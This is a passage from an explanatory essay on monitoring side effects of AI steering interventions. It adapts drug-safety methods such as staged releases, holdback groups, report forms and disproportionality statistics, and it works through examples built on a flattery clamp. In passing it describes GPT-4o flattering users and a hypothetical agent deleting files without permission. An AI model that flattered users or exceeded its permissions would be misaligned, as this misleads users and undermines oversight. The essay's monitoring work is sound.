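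MaxSPRT has a reasonable record in medicine. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of the method on the records of about eight million insured Americans. MaxSPRT detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs included as harmless controls. But it can also mislead, and Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, cite the example of the shingles vaccine Shingrix. Early monitoring suggested a fivefold increase in Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the increase did not last as more data came in.

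An AI lab can usually pause a release to investigate a signal without doing much harm. A false alarm about the flattery clamp leaves some users with a flattering assistant for another week, whereas a false alarm about a vaccine may leave people unprotected against a disease. The lab could therefore reasonably accept more than a 5% chance of a false alarm to detect side effects sooner. It should be more reluctant to accept that risk if the intervention is a safeguard, such as a clamp that prevents the model from giving instructions for making weapons.

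### Stopping rules for the flattery clamp

The clamp could be released in four stages. The table assumes that staff have 5,000 conversations a day and the clamp causes 4 extra dismissive replies per 10,000 conversations.

| Stage | Steered conversations a day | Extra dismissive replies a day | Shortest stay | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5,000 | 2 at most | 1 week | Text breaks down, the clamp affects the wrong conversations, or an expert tester's objection is unresolved |
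| 1% of users | 100,000 | 40 | 2 weeks | Dismissive replies cross the threshold, overall or in a group chosen beforehand, or the group sizes do not match |
| 10% of users | 1 million | 400 | 2 weeks | The same, or another harm named before release crosses its own threshold |
| All but 1% of users | 9.9 million | 3,960 | No end date | The same, or users do worse over time than those without the clamp |

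The durations are close to Microsoft's, which are up to a week for each employee stage and two to four weeks for later ones. Two weeks at 1% is far longer than the lab needs to collect 39,000 conversations, but it includes two weekends and gives people time to return. Nobody has tested the proposed rules on a steered product.

The staff stage can catch gross faults and confirm that the exposure records are correct, but it is nearly useless for detecting rare harm. By the rule of three, a week of 35,000 staff conversations without a serious fault would still be consistent with a rate of one in 12,000, and staff are unlike other users. Anthropic's staff missed the Claude Code faults partly because many of them were using a different build from the public one. The company has promised that more staff will use the exact public version, and that changes which might make the model less capable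 will get a waiting period and a gradual release. The rule about expert testers comes from the GPT-4o case. Testers' unease can't prove that a model is harmful, but it can justify delaying the release while someone designs a test for what they noticed.

For Korean speakers, two weeks at 1% gives 14,000 steered conversations, with 2.8 dismissive replies expected. That is slightly more than the average the test needs to detect a threefold increase, so there is a fair chance of missing the harm at this stage. The lab should continue the same count into the 10% stage. That stage adds 10,000 steered Korean conversations a day, so the count reaches its planned end of 20 expected events on the stage's ninth day.

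Detecting the increase takes about the same number of steered conversations at any stage, so staying longer at 1% does little to reduce the number of users who get dismissive replies before the statistic crosses the threshold. The small stage does limit harm while grading, discussion and shutdown take place, because each day of delay adds 40 dismissive replies at 1% and 400 at 10%. It also helps protect people if an unexpected harm is much more serious than the one the lab planned for. Some of the delay can be avoided through automation, as in Microsoft's system, which can shut down a release when a key measure worsens dramatically.

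### Harm that takes weeks to appear

A lab can detect rude answers by randomly assigning each conversation to the steered or unsteered version. This does not work for the over-encouraging tutoring program, because every pupil would have some steered and some unsteered lessons, leaving no group of pupils without steering. In that case, the lab has to assign each user to one version and keep them on it.

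*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment so far. The researchers made a vector that steered an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, towards or away from seeking a personal relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five steering strengths, from −1 to 1, for four weeks of short conversations every weekday. A separate group of 1,506 had one conversation and returned a month later.

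In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew. After a month, users of the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Among people who had only one conversation, steering had no clear effect on this inclination. Anyone relying on a short test would therefore have seen the appeal but not the attachment. They might also have misjudged the steering strength, because attachment was greatest at about 0.5 and lower at 1.

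The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person would come to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern is a warning sign, not a diagnosis, and steering had no measurable effect on emotional health over the month. Participants also talked to the model on a schedule, whereas users of a product decide how much to use it. Still, the trial shows that steering can have effects on people that appear only with repeated use, and that random assignment by user can detect them.

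Rapid testing helps less with such harms. Gandhi and colleagues consider rapid cycle analysis better suited to reactions that soon follow a vaccination than to conditions that take months or years to develop, and they found no published use of it for medicines other than vaccines. If a lab uses MaxSPRT for a harm expected within 30 days, it should count each user only after those 30 days have passed. Otherwise the expected number of harms will be too high, because it will assume a full 30 days for users who have not yet had them, and a real increase will look smaller than it is.

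To detect slower harms, the lab can keep a holdback group, a random sample of users who do not get the intervention even after full release. In the last stage of the flattery clamp's release, this group is 1% of users. The group has to be large enough to reveal a change in the outcome being measured. If encouraging lessons raised the share of pupils who fail an exam from 20% to 21%, the tutoring company would need results for about 26,000 pupils in each group to detect the increase. It would also have to get those results from schools or pupils, since its logs contain only lessons.

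The company must compare everyone it originally assigned to either group, including people who have left. If the clamped assistant drives away the users it treats worst, those who remain may look content. The company should also keep the holdback group when it replaces the model and computes a new vector. The comparison then measures the effect of a policy of clamping flattery across models, which may be the only long-term effect the company can measure if it changes models every few months.

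If an intervention is beneficial, users in the comparison group miss out on that benefit. This matters little when the intervention reduces flattery, but withholding a clamp that prevents dangerous medical advice would be hard to justify. In that case, the lab could delay the clamp for a random group by a few weeks instead of withholding it for months, although the comparison would then miss harms that take longer to appear.

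After switching an intervention off, a lab should keep its record of who was in which group and continue comparing outcomes, because a pupil who learned bad habits from an encouraging tutor will still have them. Withdrawal can also cause harm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sadness about ending their conversations rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Unless the intervention is causing urgent harm, a lab can first withdraw it from a random half of its users and compare them with the half who still have it.

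## Reports from users, customers and staff

During a staged release, a lab counts harms it has already defined, but users can also report harms that nobody at the lab has thought of. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that many vaccine side effects were first identified through the US vaccine reporting system. Reports are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because most people who suffer one never report it. A lab can make each report more useful by automatically attaching a record of any intervention.

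### What a valid drug report contains

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) sets four minimum criteria for a report that a drug company sends to a regulator:

- an identifiable reporter, such as a doctor, a patient or a patient's relative
- an identifiable patient
- at least one suspected drug
- at least one suspected reaction, or another reportable event such as an overdose

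If one of these is missing, the company has to try to find it. "Identifiable" means only that a real person exists. An age or initials are enough for the patient, and the reporter can stay anonymous. A social media username is not enough by itself, and neither is a doctor's remark that 20 patients had the reaction. Without some detail about each patient, the company can't follow up or recognise a second report of the same case.

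Someone who reports a drug reaction doesn't have to show that the drug caused it. An unsolicited report counts as a suspicion that the drug was the cause, even if the reporter never says so. This rule brings in many reports of coincidences, but also the first report of a harm that nobody expected. Company staff have to keep the reporter's own words and avoid adding inferences. They follow up first on serious reactions that the drug's labelling doesn't list.

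### A report form for a steered model

Chatbot users reporting a side effect can't be expected to name the steering vector, unlike patients, who usually know the name of their drug. The product can supply this information by attaching the exposure record, the lab's log of what it applied to the conversation, to the report.

| Drug report | AI product report | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | An account, or contact details for someone without one | The reporter |
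| Patient | The person affected, who may not be the user | The reporter |
| Suspected drug | The exposure record, even if it shows no intervention | The product |
| Suspected reaction | What happened and what it led to, in the reporter's own words | The reporter |

The product should attach the record to reports about unsteered conversations too, since the lab needs those reports for comparison. Staff should decide what kind of harm a report describes before they see the record. Otherwise they might read more coldness into a reply because they know the flattery clamp was on.

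The report form should ask an open question before listing any categories. If it offered only "inaccurate", "offensive" and "too long", a user in distress who got a dismissive reply might pick the wrong one or give up. The form should also ask whether the problem arose in one reply or developed over time. Dai, Raji and colleagues give the example of someone reporting that a model has been telling their partner for two weeks that the partner is a "chosen one". The product has to attach the exposure record for the full two weeks to a report like that.

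This form is an adaptation of medical practice, and no lab appears to have published results from using one to monitor steering.

### Who is missing from each channel

| Channel | Main strength | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons | Many reports, each tied to one reply | People who like a harmful reply, and people who leave without pressing anything |
| Complaint forms | Detail, including harm that builds up | People who don't know about the form or are too upset to fill it in |
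| Business customers | Records of many similar tasks | The customer's own users, unless it passes on their complaints |
| Staff | Knowledge of what has recently changed | People whose language, needs or version of the product differ from those of staff |
| Public incident databases | Independence from the company | People whose harm never becomes news |

Feedback buttons are the easiest channel to use, but their ratings are also the easiest to misread. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 became more flattering partly because the company had trained it on users' ratings. When a feature is clamped to reduce flattery, a thumbs-down could mean that the user misses the flattery or that the reply was unkind. One follow-up question would help to distinguish these complaints.

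When a lab sells access to its model through other companies, people harmed by it complain to those companies, if they complain at all. Drug makers have a similar problem with their contractors and marketing partners. Under the European Medicines Agency guideline, their contracts should specify how and how quickly the partners will pass on safety information. A lab could add a similar duty to pass on complaints to its terms for business customers, and give them a conversation identifier to send with each one.

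Public incident databases mostly collect news events involving any kind of AI system. When Dai, Raji and colleagues checked one, the latest entry described police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. An entry like this documents how people used a system, so it can't show whether a particular version of a chatbot had become colder to users in distress.

Social media can bring problems to light faster, but those that make a good post get more attention. GPT-4o's flattery affected almost everyone and was easy to make fun of, and OpenAI withdrew the April update within days. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Many of those cases had been going on for weeks, so the update could not fully explain them, and Dai, Raji and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI. They suggest that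 likes and reposts on Twitter made the flattery look like a general fault, while Reddit's long personal stories did not do the same for the delusions. They admit this is speculation and that delusions are a harder problem to fix.

Reporting channels don't reach people affected by an agent whose output nobody reads. Suppose a steered agent sorts job applications overnight. An applicant it wrongly rejects gets a standard letter and doesn't know that an AI was involved, while the employer sees a plausible shortlist. A lab could accept reports from people who have never used its product, as drug regulators do from friends and relatives. It could also require customers to print a reference number on any decision an agent makes, so that the lab can match an outsider's complaint to the right exposure record. But these measures would help only applicants who suspect that something went wrong, so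 the lab has to examine the agent's work to find the others.

### How many harms go unreported

In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that used intensive monitoring to find drug reactions, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for serious reactions.

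The reporting rate also varies greatly from place to place. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% of which were reported to the national programme. In a single-centre Australian study, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. A lab therefore can't estimate the number of harms by multiplying its complaints by a standard factor.

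A change in the reporting rate can hide a side effect completely. Suppose users of the assistant in the running example report 6% of dismissive replies, in line with the medical median. Without the clamp, the assistant gives 2,000 such replies a day, and the lab receives 120 reports. With the clamp, the number of dismissive replies triples to 6,000. If users who feel dismissed tend to give up on the assistant, and so report only 2% of these replies, the lab still receives 120 reports a day.

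Patients often fail to report adverse drug reactions because they don't know a reporting system exists or are confused about how it works, according to a review of 21 studies covered in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*. Those who do report often want to spare other patients the same reaction. An AI lab could appeal to that motive by telling people what it changed because of their reports. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), citing their earlier review, note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that health professionals' knowledge and attitudes also matter. Customer-support staff are in a similar position at an AI company, and might close a complaint about an unkind reply as a matter of taste.

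Easier reporting brings in more reports, but not necessarily the most important ones. Reports in the European database increased after new EU rules took effect in 2012, mainly because people outside the health professions reported more non-serious drug reactions, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*. A prominent feedback button would probably have a similar effect, so the lab would need staff or software to pick out the serious and unexpected cases.

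Publicity changes the number of reports too. Drug regulators call it stimulated reporting when a warning letter, lawsuit or news story leads more people to report a reaction. The European Medicines Agency still counts these reports as spontaneous. I think that is right, because a patient who first connects a symptom with a drug after reading the news may be correct. But a rise in reports after a news story is weak evidence that the harm has become more common. Publicity also produces duplicates. One user might press the feedback button, fill in the complaint form and post a screenshot, which other people then send to the lab. Conversation identifiers would let the lab merge the button report with the complaint, but not always with the screenshots.

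### Complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026

Two episodes at Anthropic, neither involving steering, show how hard it can be to find real faults behind a large number of complaints. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. At first this looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often.

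The faults overlapped, according to the company's dates for two of them, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August and became more common from 29 August until 4 September. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and to a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, from 26 August to 5 September. For ten days, a bad answer from Sonnet 4 might have been caused by either bug or by neither. Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug began.

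Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. In a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic admitted that this kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs. The company could therefore learn from a complaint on social media that something was wrong without seeing the evidence. With a form attached to the conversation, a company can ask the user for permission to read it. If each complaint had also recorded which server handled the request, Anthropic could have checked early whether certain servers accounted for a disproportionate share of complaints.

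The company had similar trouble in spring 2026, when three separate changes made Claude Code worse. Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first it struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Some users said the model was forgetful and repetitive and chose tools oddly. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes a single bug caused both sets of complaints. A lab that sorted reports by subject might have sent the complaints about usage limits to its billing team and never connected them to the others.

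Anthropic credited the fixes to people who used Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, posted an unusually detailed complaint. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she analysed 234,760 uses of software tools across 6,852 sessions. She blamed February updates in the complaint's title, but Anthropic dates the first of its three changes to 4 March. A business customer's logs can therefore be good evidence of a decline and still leave its cause uncertain. Her post drew press coverage and more than 2,200 reactions within days, which makes it hard to compare the number of complaints before and after it.

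### Whether hidden interventions suppress reports

A lab can keep an intervention secret and still get useful reports of its side effects, if each report has an exposure record attached that shows whether the intervention was active. Users then only have to notice a bad reply, whereas people reporting a drug's side effects have to name the drug. Claude Code's users, for example, reported the symptoms of a bug that neither they nor Anthropic knew about. The same approach would suit the hidden safeguard Anthropic announced for Claude Fable 5, since users had no way of knowing whether it had affected their answers.

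Secrecy does more damage when the harm looks like an ordinary failure. A dismissive reply to someone in distress is upsetting whatever caused it. But a programmer whose harmless request triggers a hidden safeguard may get mediocre code and conclude that the model is bad at that task, or that the request was badly worded. With a visible notice, the programmer would know that a better answer had been available. The argument against secrecy is therefore strong for interventions that weaken answers, and weaker for changes of manner, such as the flattery clamp.

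Visible safeguards invite probing, as Anthropic argued, and people who want a safeguard removed could file false complaints. Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that people may try to game a reporting system, and compare this to review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product with hostile reviews. An exposure record helps guard against this because the lab can check whether a reported conversation took place and what the model wrote.

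Knowing that a clamp is active can also bias honest reports. Suppose the flattery clamp is harmless and the lab applies it to 10% of conversations, with a notice in each. If the notice makes users twice as likely to complain, the clamped conversations will account for about 18% of complaints, and the notice's effect will look like a side effect of the clamp.

For an always-on intervention, the lab can avoid much of this by announcing the trial to everyone without telling individual users which version they have. Publicity then affects both groups about equally. If the clamp runs in 10% of conversations and triples the rate of dismissive replies, those conversations will produce 25% of the complaints about such replies, even if the announcement doubles the total. Some users will guess their group from the assistant's tone, and no lab has published a test of the method on a steered product.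 The method also can't work for a safeguard that users can detect because it refuses requests or switches models. After the comparison ends, the lab can tell people who complained which version they had.

### Aggregated individual reporting

A lab that handles complaints one at a time may miss a problem that hundreds of users share. To address this, Dai, Raji and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people report specific experiences with one named system and an organisation combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves. Certain findings lead to action, such as restoring an earlier version of the model. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for an AI system.

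Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast two US government databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no resulting enforcement or legislation. The vaccine reporting system exists to find patterns, and health agencies investigate when a reaction appears unusually often.

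The developer, a business customer or an outside body could run a reporting scheme for an AI product. The developer knows what it changed and can reverse it, but it can also ignore or conceal the findings. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but it has little information beyond the reports and often lacks lasting funding. To monitor steering, it would also need the developer to disclose which conversations received the intervention. Business customers fall between the two. In one study, a hospital system collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes up appointments, and grouping the comments revealed kinds of error that may affect patients' safety. This is an early result, but it comes from an AI product in real use.

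Good evidence from many users doesn't guarantee that a company will act. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension. The foundation found that the site's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted watching, and that non-English speakers had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result.

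Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test that finds which groups of people a system harms most. For each group, the test compares its share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. Let β be the ratio of the two shares, and let b be the most by which the group could be over-reporting, compared with the average person. Then

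relative risk ≥ β / b

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and it over-reports by at most 25%, it suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. The test updates after every report and corrects for both the repeated looks and the number of groups.

They tried the test on past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, entered the reports in the order they arrived, and allowed a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The test singled out men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and 20 April 2021, depending on the version of the test and the ratio it required. Researchers originally confirmed that young men were most at risk only through later analyses.

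The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which reaction to look for. They suggest that early case studies would have pointed an administrator to myocarditis. They also had to estimate the size of each group by multiplying the vaccination figures for age and sex. An AI lab would have exact figures for its users' languages and for who received an intervention.

The hardest number to find is b. It should be close to 1 when the lab assigns the clamp at random and users don't know their group, but it could be far from 1 when the lab compares languages. If the report form is badly translated into Korean, for example, Korean speakers will under-report, and the test may miss a harm that falls mainly on them. To check, the lab could have Korean-speaking graders read a random sample of conversations, then count how many of the harms they find had led to a report.

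### Reporting to governments

A government system would give people somewhere to report a harm if they don't trust the company. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend adverse-event reporting to monitor AI after release. They argue that existing regulators could deal with some of the harms it reveals without new AI-specific powers, and that the reports would show where new powers are needed. This is a policy proposal, so there are no results to judge it by.

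Bommasani and colleagues discuss thresholds for deciding which companies a policy covers, such as the computing power used to train a model or the number of its users. Either threshold could exclude a small company that steers an open model for a few thousand customers, even though it has more reason to steer than a large lab does. A government form would also need a code that the company could match to its exposure record, so that an official could find out whether the clamp was on when an assistant was dismissive.

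Unlike a company's complaint form, a shared database would also hold reports about many companies' products, so officials could check whether one product attracts an unusually large share of a particular complaint.

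## Disproportionality analysis of the reports

Drug regulators usually can't turn reports into a rate of harm. They may have 30 reports of liver damage from a new medicine, but as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out, spontaneous reports contain nothing about people who took it and stayed well. Disproportionality analysis instead compares reports with one another. If liver damage makes up 3% of the reports about the new medicine and 1% of the reports about other medicines, the difference is worth investigating.

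An AI lab could calculate the same ratios for complaints about a steered model, but because it has exposure records, it could also divide complaints by conversations to get an ordinary rate. The ratios are still worth understanding because outsiders often have no other measure and because the ratios can mislead in ways that are easy to overlook.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose the developer in the running example releases the flattery clamp to 1% of users for ten days and keeps a comparison group ten times as large. That gives 1 million steered conversations and 10 million unsteered ones. Users in both groups send one report per 1,000 conversations, and staff sort the reports by subject.

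| | Dismissive replies | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| Unsteered | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

At the rates in the running example, the model gave 600 dismissive replies with the clamp and 2,000 without it, so users reported 5% of those replies in each group.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the simplest measure, using reports to the UK's Yellow Card scheme. The proportional reporting ratio compares the harm's share of the reports in the two rows:

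PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here that is 3% divided by 1%, or 3.0. The reporting odds ratio uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

This comes to 3.06. Its 95% confidence interval is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

which runs from 2.03 to 4.63. Most of the width comes from the smallest number in the table, the 30 steered reports of dismissive replies. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks argued for the odds ratio in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004), but when a harm makes up a small share of the reports, as here, the two measures give nearly the same answer.

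The third common measure is the information component, which Bate, Lindquist and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, applied to the World Health Organization's database. It compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if steering made no difference to what people complain about. Dismissive replies account for 130 of all 11,000 reports, so 1,000 steered reports should include about 11.8 of them. The formula is

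IC = log₂(a / E), where E = (a + b)(a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

The result is log₂(30 / 11.8), or about 1.3. A value of 0 means that the complaint is as common as expected, and each additional point means twice as many reports relative to the expected number. The observed count is 2.5 times the expected count, not 3 times, because the total includes the steered reports, which raise the expected count.

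### Thresholds for a closer look

Evans and colleagues require at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 for a possible signal. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers in the table are from those expected if steering and complaint type were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than 5% of the time. The flattery clamp passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 29.

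*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists a common alternative, which requires at least three or five reports and a 95% interval entirely above 1. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on signal detection, in force since November 2017, also favours using the lower end of the interval. When there are few reports, the interval is wide and its lower end is far below the ratio, so a high ratio based on little evidence doesn't pass. According to the guidance, this rule works better alone than with a minimum ratio added, and requiring the lower end to exceed some figure above 1 could miss real harms that cause only a modest increase. A lab that gets too many false alarms should raise the minimum number of reports instead.

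If only a tenth as many users had complained, the lab would have 3 reports of dismissive replies among 100 steered reports and 10 among 1,000 unsteered ones. The PRR would still be 3.0, but the interval for the odds ratio would run from 0.83 to 11.3 and chi-squared would be 1.6, so neither rule would flag the clamp.

Some harms are serious enough to review before a third report arrives. European regulators keep a list of designated medical events, which are usually caused by a medicine when they occur, and reviewers look at reports of these events regardless of the statistics. A lab could keep a similar list that includes harms such as an assistant encouraging suicide or an agent deleting files without permission. A single report of a listed harm would then be enough for someone to read the transcript.

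Regulators call a result that passes the thresholds a signal of disproportionate reporting. It counts as a full signal only if it still looks worth investigating after someone has read the reports. Evans and colleagues tried their criteria on 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 drug-reaction combinations that met them. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably due to the patient's underlying disease, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. An AI lab should expect a similar mixture. For example, complaints that the clamped assistant no longer praises people's work would easily pass the thresholds, but they describe the intended effect.

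### Shrinking estimates based on few reports

Small counts can produce very large ratios of observed to expected reports. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of one report where only 0.01 would be expected, a ratio of 100. In a large database, chance can produce many such ratios. DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) screened US reports on 1,398 drugs and 952 reactions, or about 1.3 million combinations, and most cells in tables of this kind contain a 0 or a 1. Ranking the combinations by raw ratio would fill the top of the list with coincidences.

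Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from an assumption about how large the ratios usually are, called a prior, and using the reports to revise it. One simple prior that Tan and colleagues use gives

estimated ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

When there is one report and 0.01 were expected, the estimate shrinks from 100 to 2.94. For the flattery clamp, with 30 reports observed and 11.8 expected, it shrinks only from 2.54 to 2.48. The first estimate shrinks far more because adding half a report to the expected count makes 0.01 51 times larger but increases 11.8 by only about 4%.

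The prior that Bate and colleagues used pulls the information component towards 0, the value for no association. DuMouchel instead recommended estimating the prior from the table itself, an approach called empirical Bayes. As Tan and colleagues explain, his method treats the combinations as a mixture of two groups, typically a large one with ratios around 1 and a small one with higher ratios. It estimates the size and spread of each group from the data. A common threshold for a later version of this method requires the lower end of a 90% interval to be at least 2.

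Shrinkage has worked well in practice. In tests, Bate and colleagues' method found the link between the blood-pressure drug captopril and coughing early, and did not flag the heart drug digoxin for rashes or acne, which are common enough to appear in reports with the drug by coincidence. The technique has been used routinely on the World Health Organization's database since 1998. According to *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007), it has helped find harms that are now well established, including glaucoma from the epilepsy drug topiramate.

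Assuming that most combinations are unrelated is sensible for drugs but may not be for steering. In the experiments by Ong and colleagues, steering one behaviour typically changed many others, though most of those changes might be too small to lead to a complaint. If real side effects are common, a prior borrowed from medicine would shrink the estimates for many of them too far. An AI lab could estimate its own prior, but with 50 interventions and 200 types of complaint it would have only 10,000 combinations to learn from, less than a hundredth as many as DuMouchel had.

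### How other complaints mask a harm

Now suppose the clamp also makes the assistant blunt, and the steered users send another 1,000 complaints about its bluntness. They get the same number of dismissive replies as before and report them just as often.

| | Before the bluntness complaints | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Steered reports of dismissive replies | 30 of 1,000 | 30 of 2,000 |
| Proportional reporting ratio | 3.0 | 1.5 |
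| Reporting odds ratio (95% interval) | 3.06 (2.03 to 4.63) | 1.51 (1.00 to 2.27) |
| Information component | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Reports per million conversations, steered | 30 | 30 |
| Reports per million conversations, unsteered | 10 | 10 |

The PRR has fallen below 2, and the odds ratio's interval now just includes 1, so the clamp no longer meets either set of criteria for a signal. The rate of reports per conversation is still three times as high with the clamp as without it.

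Dividing each count in the table by the number of conversations shows why:

PRR = rate ratio for this harm / rate ratio for all reports

A rate ratio is the number of reports per conversation with the intervention, divided by the number without it. At first the clamp tripled reports of dismissive replies and left the total unchanged, so the PRR was 3 / 1. The bluntness complaints then doubled the total, and the PRR fell to 3 / 2. The PRR therefore equals the rate ratio for a harm only when the intervention leaves the total number of reports per conversation unchanged.

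Drug safety specialists call it masking when other reports hide a disproportion. Here the bluntness complaints would themselves be an obvious signal, and the lab might fix the bluntness without noticing the dismissive replies. The lab can guard against this by recalculating the PRR without the largest category of complaint. If few users of the unsteered model complained about bluntness, the PRR for dismissive replies would return to about 3.0.

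Masking can also come from the comparison group. Suppose a shared database has 10,000 reports about other assistants, 100 of them about dismissive replies. A rude assistant then adds 1,000 reports, 300 of them about dismissive replies. The comparison share rises from 1% to 3.6%, and the clamped assistant's PRR falls from 3.0 to 0.8. The European Medicines Agency warns that masking may be worse in a narrow group of reports. For example, an analysis limited to the main users of one class of drugs may miss effects that the whole class shares. Similarly, if every popular assistant had its flattery turned down, comparing them with one another would hide a harm they all shared.

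An intervention that works well can create false signals under the same formula. Suppose half of the unsteered reports are complaints about flattery, and the clamp eliminates these and changes nothing else. Total reports per conversation halve, so every other type of complaint doubles its share and has a PRR of 2.0. A lab looking only at shares could conclude that the clamp had made the assistant worse in many unrelated ways.

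Researchers often overlook these limits when they publish. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) presents READUS-PV, a checklist from a panel of 34 experts. The panel cited evidence that over 75% of published disproportionality studies left out essential information and that more than two thirds of authors overstated or misinterpreted their findings. The checklist asks authors to describe the database, identify the comparison group and state any threshold they used. Authors must also make clear that the analysis alone cannot prove causation or measure how often a harm occurs. In a companion paper, Fusaroli and colleagues explain that the contents of the database strongly affect the results, partly because of masking.

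The checklist may improve the papers without making the signals they report more reliable. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes its practical value in reducing false positives as still speculative. A lab that published these ratios could go beyond the checklist by including the number of conversations for each row of the table, so that readers could calculate the rates.

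### When to use rates

When the lab knows the exposure counts, it should normally start with rates. In the running example, it has 30 reports per million steered conversations and 10 per million unsteered ones. The rate ratio is 3.0, with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 4.5, and the number of complaints about bluntness doesn't affect it. The lab can also calculate the difference, 20 extra reports per million conversations, which gives some idea of the scale of the problem. A PRR of 3.0 doesn't, because it could correspond to twenty extra reports or two thousand. Both rates still count only the harms that people report.

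The advantage of disproportionality ratios over rates is that they can cancel out a general increase in complaints. If a notice about a harmless clamp doubled all complaints from steered users, the rate ratio for dismissive replies would be 2, falsely suggesting a harm, while the PRR would be 1. If the clamp tripled dismissive replies and the notice also doubled all complaints, the rate ratio would be 6 and the PRR would be 3. The European Medicines Agency notes that changes in disproportionality over time are less sensitive to general publicity about a product than changes in the number of reports are.

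This works only if the notice increases all complaints by the same proportion. A notice that the developer has reduced flattery would probably prompt more complaints about tone than about arithmetic, so the PRR would exaggerate the harm too. The lab should calculate both measures and look into any large difference. If reports of nearly everything have doubled but their shares are the same, users may just be reporting more. If reports of one harm have tripled while its share has hardly moved, masking is a likely explanation.

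### Triggers, overlapping interventions and duplicates

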